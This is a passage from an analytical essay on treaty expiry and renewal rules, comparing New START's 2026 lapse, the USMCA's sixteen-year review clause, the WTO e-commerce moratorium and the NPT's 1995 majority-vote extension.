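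The governments at least discussed an informal arrangement, and may have come close to one. The day after the treaty expired, a reporter asked the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov about an Axios story that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had considered observing the limits for at least six months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". Six months later, *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026), in the Moscow business daily Kommersant, reported that the two countries had made such a deal in February. That report is hard to reconcile with Peskov's answer and Trump's public position.

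Kommersant's account of Russian policy is more reliable. Russia declared unilaterally that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but Washington made no matching promise. According to Interfax's *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации*, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained in August that the Americans were keeping themselves free to exceed the limits "at any moment".

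### Ending the limits by doing nothing

To leave New START before its term ended, the United States would have had to decide that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, describe those events to Russia in writing, and wait three months. It could let the treaty expire without doing any of this. It did not have to answer Putin's offer, which he made without a letter, and it never formally did. By contrast, it had to give notice and state its reasons when it left the ABM and INF treaties, which had no expiry date.

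A fixed-term treaty can expire without either government taking any action. This matters most when a government is undecided, because the treaty can end before that government has settled its policy. Over seven months, Trump warned about the loss of nuclear restrictions, then praised the Russian offer, and then called the treaty a bad deal. If New START had rolled over automatically, the same indecision would have kept it in force.

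Even with a rollover clause, a determined government could have left the treaty. Trump could have given three months' notice, and Russia had already abandoned verification without using the exit clause. The mutual-consent rule was only partly responsible for the expiry in 2026. The treaty also limited extensions, so even if both presidents had wanted a lawful one, they would have needed an amendment and the Senate's approval.

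The International Law Commission predicted that states unhappy with a fixed-term treaty would wait for it to end, and the American complaint about China is close to the situation it had in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's arsenal grew from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. To leave the treaty early because of this growth, the United States would have had to use the withdrawal clause or meet the strict conditions of Article 62, but it needed to do neither once the term ended.

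Putin's offer probably also weakened Russia's bargaining position. Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them, so the United States could benefit from Russian restraint for a time without committing itself. In the bargaining model, this improved the American fallback, which gave Washington less reason to hurry. Russia may still have had good reasons to make the offer, including the propaganda value of appearing responsible and avoiding the cost of an arms race.

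These treaties are weaker evidence of how a state with a large lead would act. By 2026 the United States and Russia each had roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed, and each could expect the other to match a build-up. A state far ahead of its treaty partners would have less to fear from the end of the limits, so it could demand more in return for agreeing to an extension.

### What outlives the treaty

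Restraint does not always end when a treaty expires. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT I freeze for well over a year after its legal term ended, and they mostly observed SALT II although it never legally bound them. In each case, both governments had reasons for restraint besides legal obligation. New weapons were expensive, talks were under way or at least possible, and a government that broke the limits could expect the other to follow.

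Such informal restraint is easy to withdraw. Reagan ended American observance of SALT II with an announcement, and no clause obliged him to give notice or wait. The other side therefore has no guaranteed time to prepare, whereas even SORT's weak exit clause required three months' notice.

The end of New START also removed several legal duties that informal observance of the warhead limits does not replace:

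- **Inspections.** Each side had the right to visit the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases to check the numbers it had declared.
- **Data and notifications.** The parties had to maintain a shared database and notify each other of changes in their forces.
- **Non-interference.** Neither side could obstruct the other's satellites and other remote means of monitoring, or conceal weapons from them.
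- **A standing forum.** The parties could take disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Russia had blocked much of the treaty's verification since 2023, so the expiry mainly ended a right to verification rather than a working system. That right still had some value because, while the treaty was in force, a later Russian government could have resumed inspections without a new negotiation, and the United States could call Russia's refusal a breach.

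The loss of inspections also matters more for New START than it would have for SALT. The SALT I freeze applied to missile launchers, which satellites could count fairly well. New START limited the warheads on the missiles too, and its inspectors could check how many a particular missile carried. TASS notes that the treaty never counted stored warheads that a country could deploy relatively quickly. Either side could now load some of these onto existing missiles, and the other might struggle to detect this by satellite, which makes a promise to stay below 1,550 warheads harder to trust.

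### The case for short terms

Defenders of short terms argue that they make agreements easier to ratify, because legislators who dislike a set of limits may accept them if they know when the limits will end. The SALT I Interim Agreement, for example, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States only 1,054. Congress approved the five-year agreement but urged the president to seek equal limits in any later treaty. It probably would not have accepted the same numbers permanently.

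New START gave senators a similar assurance by allowing only one extension. A later president could add up to five years without asking them, but no more. Under START I's clause, two presidents could have kept renewing an outdated treaty indefinitely.

The second argument for short terms is that expiry forces the parties to renegotiate. Weapons and rivalries change, but a state that benefits from old limits has little reason to reopen them unless they are about to end. DiNanno argued along these lines against New START, which covered one rival and one class of weapon. By 2026 his government was worried about other rivals and other weapons.

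Expiry dates have a poor record of forcing renegotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II 20 months after SALT I expired, and the Senate never approved it. START I is the best evidence that a deadline can help. Obama and Medvedev opened talks eight months before it expired and signed its successor four months afterward, so the deadline may well have hurried them, but both already wanted a new treaty. A deadline cannot do much if one side prefers having no limits, or if each side insists on terms that the other will not discuss.

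The parties also did not need an expiry date to renegotiate. A later agreement could replace any of these treaties before its term ended, and New START replaced SORT almost two years early. Negotiators can therefore update a treaty while it is still in force, which is the better arrangement in Harstad's climate model. They lose the pressure of a deadline but do not risk the treaty expiring without a replacement.

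After New START expired, the pressure to negotiate produced little. The United States wanted China included, and Russia answered that Britain and France should then join too. Putin said on 1 October 2026 that Russia was ready to resume talks, but on 20 October Ryabkov reported that there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings between senior officials at international events, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

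On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On 20 November, Ryabkov said that the declaration might become a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

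## Unanimous renewal decided years before expiry, as in the USMCA

Under New START, the two governments could put off a decision on extension until the last days of the term. Negotiators who want to keep a unanimity rule can avoid this by scheduling the decision years before expiry. The United States, Mexico and Canada did so in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020 and keeps most trade between them free of tariffs. The three governments first decide on renewal six years into a 16-year term, so if one refuses, the agreement still has ten years to run.

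### How Article 34.7 works

The procedure has four steps, according to the official text in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023):

1. The agreement ends after 16 years, on 1 July 2036, unless all three parties confirm that they want another 16-year term.
2. On the sixth anniversary, the three trade ministers meet for a joint review. A party that wants changes can submit recommendations at least a month beforehand.
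3. Each head of government confirms in writing whether they wish to extend. If all three do, the extension is automatic, and the next review follows within six years.
4. If any of them does not, the ministers must hold a review every year for the rest of the term. The three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time before it expires.

The law firm White & Case points out in *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) that a late extension requires only written confirmation from the three leaders, not formal renegotiation. If they renew at every six-year review, the expiry date is never less than ten years away. The wording leaves some doubt about when the new 16-year term begins. A renewal in July 2026 would have lasted until 2052 if the parties added 16 years to the existing term, or until 2042 if they counted from the review.

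Under Article 34.6, each party can also withdraw on six months' written notice. If the United States withdrew, the agreement would continue between Mexico and Canada. If it instead kept refusing to renew, the agreement would end for all three in July 2036. The long countdown to expiry protects the other parties only against a refusal to renew, since any party can still leave in six months.

The 16-year term was a compromise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the first Trump administration proposed a five-year sunset clause, with the president deciding whether to continue. A US trade official argued that governments update an agreement only under political pressure. Canada and Mexico replied that the uncertainty would deter investment, and some members of Congress agreed. Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, defended the final clause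 as an alternative to "eternal" trade agreements with no periodic review.

### The first review

In December 2025 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress that he would recommend an extension only if the parties could resolve certain issues, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Won’t Rubberstamp USMCA Extension, Greer Says*. His complaints about Canada included its dairy policy, its treatment of digital services and provincial bans on American alcohol. On Mexico, he raised agriculture, labour and energy. He also mentioned changes to the rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from the region for it to cross borders duty-free. The administration wanted more cars made in the United States and wanted to stop Chinese companies from using Mexico to get around American tariffs, according to Business Report's *US opts to renegotiate rather than extend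 North American trade pact*.

The ministers met by video on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported renewing the agreement for another 16 years, but the United States did not agree to renew it "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement stayed in force. Later that month, Greer, the US trade representative, told senators that he wanted interim deals by the end of the year, according to Forbes México's *Jefe de Comercio de EU busca alcanzar acuerdos provisionales sobre el T-MEC* (2026).

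The United States has since dealt with Mexico and Canada separately. Mexico has agreed to create a mechanism to review foreign investment in sensitive industries and to improve its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports, according to El Financiero's *Acuerdo comercial entre México y EU ‘casi’ está cerrado* (2026). President Claudia Sheinbaum said on 27 November that the two sides had resolved some 90 American complaints about non-tariff trade barriers (The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026)).

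In return, Mexico wants lower American tariffs, which reach 50 per cent on steel and aluminium and 25 per cent on cars. Infobae's *Sheinbaum y Trump podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (2026) cites a Politico report, based on three unnamed sources, that the presidents hope to sign an interim deal at the G20 summit in Florida. Neither government had published a text as of 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Pushes for Tariff Deal Before G20* (2026). The deal would cut tariffs and might help prepare for talks on renewing the USMCA, but it would not itself renew the treaty.

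Canada has had a harder time. In August the United States imposed 50 per cent tariffs on some Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) puts the value of the goods at about $20 billion. Trump has also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian cars and parts from 1 January. According to *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney described the talks in November as "two steps forward, one step back" and said he would accept only a deal in Canada's interests.

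The United States has obtained concessions from Mexico without yet consenting to renewal. How much the renewal clause contributed is unclear. The United States imposed its tariffs under domestic laws separate from the agreement, and could have done so even if the USMCA had no expiry date. The tariffs also do immediate harm, whereas expiry is ten years away. Mexico seems to have made its concessions mainly to obtain tariff relief. If so, the United States can still ask for something else in exchange for renewal.

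Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) describes the review as a procedural success that unfortunately became entangled with tariffs, border security, fentanyl and migration. The commentary recommends that future reviews focus on how the agreement is working. That would probably produce better reviews, but Article 34.7 does not require it. A head of government can withhold consent for any reason, including one unrelated to trade.

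### What a ten-year countdown changes

Canada and Mexico now have time to wait for a different American government. The United States will hold two presidential elections before July 2036, and any later president can join the other two leaders in confirming an extension. Mexico is already weighing whether to wait on tariffs. Antonio Garza, a former US ambassador there, thinks it must either accept an interim compromise now or hold out while a newly Democratic House of Representatives challenges the president's tariff powers (Texas Border Business' *Former Ambassador Sees Difficult Trade Choices Ahead for Mexico and Canada* (2026)).

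Canada and Mexico can also use the time to depend less on the United States. Carney has said that Canada would look for European and Asian partners in the car industry if the American tariffs stay, and he agreed with Xi Jinping in November to ease restrictions on Canadian pork. In the bargaining model, this leaves Canada better off if renewal fails, so it would concede less to secure renewal. But the tariffs alone may have been reason enough for Canada to do this.

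The long countdown means the United States loses little at first by refusing to renew. American exporters keep their access to both markets until the agreement expires, and any loss from expiry falls on a later administration. Even for a government that plans far ahead, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a yearly loss that starts in ten years counts for only 61 per cent of the same loss starting today. A president who would never let the agreement expire can therefore refuse to renew it in year six and see what Canada and Mexico offer.

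Canada and Mexico can discount a distant expiry in the same way, so the threat is weaker too, though it should grow as 2036 approaches. If the three governments have not renewed by then, they will face the same last-minute bargaining as the parties to New START.

The uncertainty affects businesses sooner, because a company planning a factory in Mexico or Canada to supply American customers for twenty years has to consider what happens after 2036. It can remove much of that risk by building in the United States, so the uncertainty probably hurts Mexico and Canada more than the United States. It may even suit an American government that wants manufacturing to move home.

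The refusal also gives the United States at least nine more scheduled reviews before the agreement expires. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that it could use them to press for concessions on digital trade or on materials from countries such as China. If it agreed to renew, the reviews would go back to every six years. A leading state that finds annual reviews useful therefore has a reason to keep refusing, or to demand more in return for its consent. It can make demands at other times, but a scheduled review obliges the other governments to attend and hear them.

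### Renewals with little or no runway

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, a framework for joint research, in January 1979, and the two governments renewed it roughly every five years. As the term neared its end in August 2023, some Republicans in Congress were arguing that the agreement helped China's military, and the Biden administration sought only a six-month extension. After a second six-month extension, the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year renewal, backdated to the day of the lapse. The US State Department said the new version covered only basic research and did not support work on critical and emerging technologies.

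The short extensions gave the negotiators another year, but China had to agree to each one. Under Article 34.7, Canada and Mexico have their ten years whether or not the United States agrees. The gap of three and a half months in 2024 did little lasting damage, because research projects can usually continue that long without a framework agreement.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) left themselves even less time. In 1998 they agreed to a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, films and music. They renewed it 11 times in 27 years, usually for two years (Ambey's *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (2026)). Each renewal required a consensus. In 2024 they extended the moratorium until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first (Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free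 pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* (2026)). They therefore had to decide whether to renew it at the same meeting where it would expire.

That conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March without an agreement. Its chairman said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The main dispute was over how long to extend the moratorium. The United States had wanted to make it permanent and then pushed for four or five years, while Brazil resisted anything beyond two. India, a long-standing critic of the moratorium, was willing to continue it until 2030 on certain conditions. The moratorium lapsed even though these governments might all have preferred some extension to none. Article 34.7 avoids disputes over length by fixing a renewal at 16 years, so each leader only has to answer yes or no.

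The WTO case also shows that unanimity does not always favour the strongest party. Brazil blocked the extension that the United States wanted, even though the United States had the most valuable digital industry to protect. In May, 19 members, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, agreed among themselves not to impose the duties for an unspecified period, Nation Thailand reported. A larger group, which now has 67 members but does not include the United States, has made interim arrangements for an e-commerce agreement that bans such duties among its parties. India and Pakistan question the use of WTO institutions to run it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

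The WTO's General Council met in October and made no decision on the lapsed moratorium (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Ambey found in July that few countries seemed in a hurry to introduce duties. Restraint has so far continued without a legal obligation, as it did after SALT I expired.

| Arrangement | When the parties decide | Time left after a refusal | Length of a renewal | Latest result |
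|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Sixth year of 16, then at any time | Ten years | Fixed at 16 years | Not renewed in July 2026; in force until 2036 |
| US–China Science and Technology Agreement | Usually as the term ends | Little or none | Negotiable | Lapsed in August 2024; renewed that December |
| WTO moratorium | At the conference where it expires | None | Negotiable | Lapsed in March 2026 |

### Trade benefits and security restraint

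Trade agreements give the remaining parties a way to penalise a state that leaves. If the United States left the USMCA, Canada and Mexico could raise tariffs on American goods and keep free trade with each other. This gives even the largest of the three economies some reason to stay. The penalty is limited because Canada and Mexico depend more on the American market than the United States does on theirs.

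Restraint in weapons is harder to withhold from one state. If five states limit their missiles and one leaves, the other four can remove the security it gets from their restraint only by building more missiles, which costs money and makes them more dangerous to one another. If they keep to the limits, the state that left still benefits, much as the United States has benefited from Russian restraint since New START expired. Governments can impose trade sanctions on a state that leaves a security treaty, but they must organise these separately and bear part of the cost.

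A long countdown is also riskier in a security treaty than in a trade agreement. Canada can spend ten years looking for new customers without harming the United States. A state that refuses to renew an arms treaty can use that time to design weapons and arrange suppliers, as far as the treaty allows, so that it can exceed the limits the day they end. The other parties can prepare too, but a state with a large technical lead will probably gain more. Late renewal is also less likely to repair the damage from a lapse. The United States and China could backdate a research agreement by three and a half months, but backdating an arms treaty would not erase what a state learned from testing a new weapon during the gap.

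## The majority vote that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

Under New START, the USMCA and the WTO moratorium, a single government could block an extension. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) instead let a majority of its parties extend it for all of them. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. In return, Article VI commits all parties, especially those five, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

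### Article X.2 and its drafting

Article X.2 required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Ending the treaty at once was not among the choices. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) describe the task as deciding how long to extend the treaty, not whether to. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over the conference.

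The clause was a compromise. According to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025), the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration but had to back down when other states, including Germany, Italy and Switzerland, objected. The Swiss government argued in 1967 that countries without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely without firm guarantees that the nuclear powers would disarm.

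Italy proposed that the treaty renew automatically for further terms of the same length, and that any government could leave at the end of a term by giving six months' notice. Bunn (1994), who had worked on the treaty as an American official, explains that the US and Soviet drafters accepted successive periods but rejected the easy exit, because they did not want a recurring date on which any state could leave for any reason. Under their text, the parties could end the treaty together, for example by choosing a short extension, but no party could leave on its own merely because a term had ended.

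Because a conference made the decision, governments also did not have to ratify the extension. Each state had accepted Article X.2 when it joined, and so had consented in advance to whatever length the majority chose. The US Senate similarly approved New START's one extension when it approved the treaty. By 1995 the NPT had 178 parties. If each had needed to ratify an extension, with the 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline assumed earlier, about nine would have missed it. An amendment would have been harder still, because any nuclear-weapon state can veto one.

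### Three lengths and two kinds of vote

Lawyers disagreed for years about what the conference could lawfully choose. Extending the treaty for a single fixed period raised a legal difficulty that an indefinite extension did not, because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. Bunn thought there was a strong case that a second conference would be illegal, in which case the treaty would end when the fixed period did. Some non-aligned states had suggested extending it for just two years, to force the nuclear powers to agree to a nuclear test ban. On Bunn's reading, the treaty could then have expired in 1997. He added that states unsure of its survival might start planning for their own nuclear weapons in the meantime.

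The third option depended on the plural "periods". Two 25-year periods with no decision between them are the same as one 50-year period, and lawyers presume that drafters include every word for a purpose. Bunn and Charles Van Doren therefore searched the negotiating record and traced the word to the Italian proposal. They concluded that the 1995 conference could set up a series of periods, each following the last automatically unless the parties voted to stop.

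The parties might instead have required a positive vote to begin each new period. That would have looked much more like a second extension conference, whereas a vote to stop would only end a series that the 1995 conference had already authorised. The two rules also have opposite defaults, so if a majority of all the parties is required, an absent state in effect opposes continuing when the vote is to begin a new period and supports it when the vote is to stop.

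| Option | Later decision | If no majority forms later |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | None | The treaty continues |
| One fixed period | None that Article X.2 clearly allows | The treaty probably ends |
| Successive periods, with a vote to continue | A majority must approve each new period | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods, with a vote to stop | A majority can prevent the next period | The treaty continues |

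Bunn recommended that, if a very large majority did not favour indefinite extension, the treaty should be renewed for successive 25-year periods unless the parties voted to stop. The treaty might then last for ever, but states without nuclear weapons would keep some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states, because every 25 years they could review progress on disarmament and threaten to halt the next renewal.

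### Ninety signatures

Extending the treaty required a majority of its 178 parties, or 90 votes, however many states attended. Low attendance could have made this a serious obstacle. Only 84 of the 140 parties had taken part in the 1990 review conference. At that attendance, a majority of all parties would have required the votes of 71 of the 84 states present, or 85 per cent.

American officials expected most of the usual absentees to support them if they came. As Craig and colleagues recount, the United States therefore proposed holding the conference in New York instead of Geneva, because more small countries had permanent missions in New York. The other parties agreed, and 175 of the 178 attended when the conference opened on 17 April 1995.

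Indefinite extension already had close to majority support in 1993, when Canadian and American surveys found about 80 parties in favour. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that 116 states spoke in the conference's opening debate and about 80 of them supported indefinite extension in some form. Ten opposed it, and seven supported other proposals.

Canada set out to prove that there was a majority for indefinite extension by collecting signatures. Its diplomats had drawn up a list of 74 states to lobby in March and April: 28 undecided, 19 leaning against indefinite extension and 27 leaning towards it. Britain supplied the draft decision, a single sentence continuing the treaty indefinitely. Canada opened the list of co-sponsors on 19 April and had 65 names by 1 May, 90 on 4 May and 103 when it presented the draft the next day. The final total was 111.

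The count of states backing extension rose slowly, partly because some supporters waited. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, along with some non-aligned states, favoured extension but wanted the nuclear-weapon states to offer something first. They feared that an early majority would cut short the negotiations on disarmament commitments.

### No agreed way to vote

The parties never agreed on how to take the vote that Article X.2 required. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, wanted a secret ballot because its members were worried about pressure. The Western and Eastern groups wanted each state to vote openly by name. This dispute delayed the conference's other rules, and the parties worked under provisional ones until 10 May. They then adopted rules that did not settle how to vote if a vote became necessary.

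Canada's list made this dispute less important. Each state that signed it publicly declared its position, so the list had much of the effect of the open vote that the non-aligned states were resisting. However, a government that signed could still vote differently in a secret ballot.

The conference had received three proposals by the 5 May deadline. Canada proposed indefinite extension in a single sentence. Mexico also proposed indefinite extension, but attached a list of disarmament measures. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed successive 25-year periods, which would continue unless the parties voted to stop. The parties had broadly agreed to vote on all the proposals at the same time and, if none won a majority, to drop the least popular and vote again.

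Canada's 103 co-sponsors did not guarantee a win under this procedure. Dhanapala and Rydell report that many of them found Mexico's draft attractive. If 14 co-sponsors had voted for Mexico's draft and Canada had gained no other votes, Canada's draft would have had 89 votes, one short of a majority. Even a final ballot between two proposals could have failed, because a vote of 88 to 87 among the 175 states present would have left both short of the required 90.

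Article X.2 did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. One government could have argued that the treaty would lapse because its first term had ended without an extension. Another could have replied that the article offered only ways of continuing the treaty, so it stayed in force until the conference chose one. The parties did not treat the treaty as expired when its 25-year anniversary passed in March, which supports the second argument, at least for a short delay. Bunn thought that the conference might have to adjourn if it lacked the votes for any option.

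Uncertainty over what would happen if the conference reached no decision probably helped the supporters of indefinite extension. Most countries without nuclear weapons valued the treaty because it assured them that their rivals would not build any either. They could threaten to deny the five nuclear powers an indefinite extension, but they might have lost a treaty they wanted if the conference deadlocked.

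### Recording a majority without a vote

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote because he thought a public division over the treaty's future would weaken it. He drafted a decision that did not ask each state whether it supported indefinite extension. His draft of 7 May stated that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension, and that the treaty would accordingly continue. Some governments were willing to accept that a majority existed but did not want the record to suggest they belonged to it. By 9 May he had removed the words "by consensus".

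The final text states that, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely. The signatures Canada had collected made that majority hard to dispute, and under Article X.2 a majority was enough to extend the treaty. On 11 May the conference adopted the decision without a vote. Of the 178 parties, 174 took part, and none formally objected.

Governments could describe the extension decision differently at home. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by a disarmament research group, notes that some claimed a victory for consensus, while others said that they had only acknowledged a fact. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the outcome more exactly as a consensus that a majority existed.

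### The package

The conference adopted two other decisions immediately before the extension, and a resolution on the Middle East immediately after it. The idea for the two decisions came from South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Dhanapala negotiated the details with a group of about 25 states.

- **A stronger review process.** The parties would continue to meet every five years to review the treaty, but would also hold preparatory meetings in each of the three preceding years. These would deal with substance as well as procedure and make recommendations.
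- **Principles and objectives.** The parties set out goals for judging one another's conduct. They included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals.
- **The Middle East.** The resolution called on all states in the region to join the treaty and to work for a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

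The resolution on the Middle East nearly upset the arrangement. Fourteen Arab states introduced a draft on 9 May that criticised Israel, which has never joined the treaty. The United States would not accept any text that named Israel. The compromise called on all states in the Middle East to join, without naming any. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it to give it more weight. Dhanapala did not believe that the Arab states would otherwise have let the extension pass without a vote.

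Diplomats immediately disagreed about whether the extension depended on these promises. Thomas Graham, who led the American campaign, said that only the extension was legally binding. He called the decisions on review and principles "politically binding" and said the drafters had deliberately avoided making the extension conditional on them. Indonesia's ambassador said the three decisions were equally important and formed a package. Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", and Egypt counted the Middle East resolution as part of the package too.

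The American reading, that the extension was unconditional, is legally stronger. The preamble to the extension decision refers to the other two decisions, but the sentence that extends the treaty contains no condition. It bases the extension on the existence of a majority, which did not depend on whether the five nuclear-weapon states later kept their promises. Rauf and Johnson regard the package as a real political bargain, but they also accept that a failure to carry it out could not cancel the extension. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), many argued that the extension was conditional because the conference had adopted the other two decisions first. That order shows what many states wanted in return for accepting the extension, but it does not give them a right to withdraw their acceptance.

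### Pressure and bargaining

Craig and colleagues argue that the United States outmanoeuvred most of the world's states and gave up almost nothing in return. In their account, the end of the Cold War removed the protection that smaller countries had when they could turn to Moscow. Vice President Al Gore led an American delegation of 58, compared with 25 at the 1985 review conference, and President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and Mexico. Mexico was especially vulnerable because an American aid package had just rescued its economy, and the US secretary of state mentioned this shortly before the conference. Mexico submitted its draft but did not seek co-sponsors.

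The United States and its allies also dealt with the non-aligned states one at a time. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, said they had looked for members willing to support a permanent treaty and tried to isolate the critics. Some governments heard hints that nuclear cooperation, and perhaps other economic dealings, might depend on their position.

Dhanapala and Rydell describe a compromise in which the Western and Eastern groups got an indefinite extension with no legal conditions, while the non-aligned states regained some leverage through regular reviews and agreed standards. The nuclear powers had also made some concessions before the conference. The United States dropped its demand for an easy way to leave the planned test ban after ten years, and on 11 April the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack. The Acronym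 Institute estimated in 1995 that as many as a third of the parties would not have accepted the extension without the package.

Dhanapala, as president of the conference, and Rauf, as a member of the Canadian delegation, had reason to think well of the outcome. But Craig and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the United States defeated a large majority. About 80 states favoured indefinite extension more than a year before the conference, and many had decided that it served their own security. The diplomatic campaign had to keep the support of these states and win over about ten more.

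The opponents also failed to organise. Several leading non-aligned governments at first dismissed 25-year periods as too close to an indefinite extension. Nigeria wanted a shorter term, and Egypt was concentrating on Israel. Some leaders agreed on the 25-year proposal at a meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April, when the conference was already under way. Other members of the movement refused to endorse it. Benin led the opposition to the proposal, with support from many African states.

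Pressure and bargaining together shaped South Africa's position. It had argued for 25-year periods, failed to unite the non-aligned states behind them, and held high-level talks with the United States and Canada. It then announced its support for indefinite extension and proposed the principles and reviews as another way of holding the five nuclear-weapon states to account.

The majority rule helps explain why the concessions were modest. In the bargaining model, supporters of an extension need to win over only enough states to reach the threshold. Once Canada had its ninetieth signature, supporters no longer needed the votes of the other 88 parties. Those parties could still offer to let the decision pass without a divisive vote. That offer had some value to the nuclear powers, since Bunn had warned that angry losers might withdraw, but much less than a veto would have had.

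Later events also suggest that the nuclear-weapon states conceded little in return for the extension. China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after promising the "utmost restraint", and France announced in June that it would resume testing. Negotiators completed the test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The preparatory meeting of 1998 agreed on little more than procedure, and the Acronym Institute thought that the nuclear-weapon states seemed to regret having conceded so much in 1995.

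Under the new review process, Kimball and Rydell note, the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010. However, the review meetings could not compel the five nuclear-weapon states to carry them out. Before 1995, other parties that were dissatisfied could threaten to vote for a short extension. Afterwards they could only criticise the five, withhold agreement on a conference document, or leave the treaty.

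### A majority that included the leading states

The conference shows that a majority clause can extend a treaty for a large and divided membership. The governments that had wanted a shorter term remained bound after 1995 without signing or ratifying anything new. Under a unanimity rule, Iran, Nigeria or any of the 14 Arab states could have blocked the extension or demanded much greater concessions in return.

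Even this evidence is incomplete, because the parties did not vote. Governments that disliked the result chose not to oppose it, so the extension did not test whether an outvoted minority would comply. Dhanapala's device avoided testing this, but it still depended on the majority clause, because a majority would have been legally irrelevant without it.

The larger limitation is that the most powerful states were on the winning side. The United States, Russia, Britain and France campaigned for indefinite extension, and China called for a "smooth" extension. They had good reason to, because the treaty barred other members from acquiring nuclear weapons and set no deadline for these five states to give up their own. In the five-state example, continuation is worth −2 to the leading state. But the United States clearly benefited from the NPT in 1995, so the majority did not need to hold it to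 the treaty against its will.

A majority vote for 25-year periods would have been a closer test of majority rule. The nuclear powers would then have faced a possible vote to end the treaty in 2020, which would have given them a reason to disarm faster. They would probably have accepted this, because they would still have preferred the treaty to none. Their acceptance would have shown that a majority could impose terms the leading states disliked, but not that it could keep them in a treaty they wanted to leave.

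Every party kept its right to withdraw under Article X.1. As under New START, a state may leave on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events, but it must explain them to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties. North Korea announced its withdrawal under this article in 2003. Italy's proposal would have let a dissatisfied state leave at the end of each term without giving a reason. The 1995 decision left Article X.1 as the ordinary way to leave, and Dhanapala warned that states could use it at any time if the five nuclear-weapon states did not keep their promises in the package.

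## Tacit renewal and notice windows in bilateral investment treaties

Governments have written tacit renewal into hundreds of bilateral investment treaties. Italy proposed the same rule for the NPT, but it never became part of that treaty.

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly, to compensate them for expropriation and to let them take their money out of the country. Most of these treaties also allow an investor to bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal. Governments had signed 2,865 of these treaties by the end of 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

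### From initial term to survival clause

Pohl (2013), in *Temporal Validity of International Investment Agreements*, surveyed 2,061 bilateral agreements for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Nearly all were investment treaties, and most go through the same stages:

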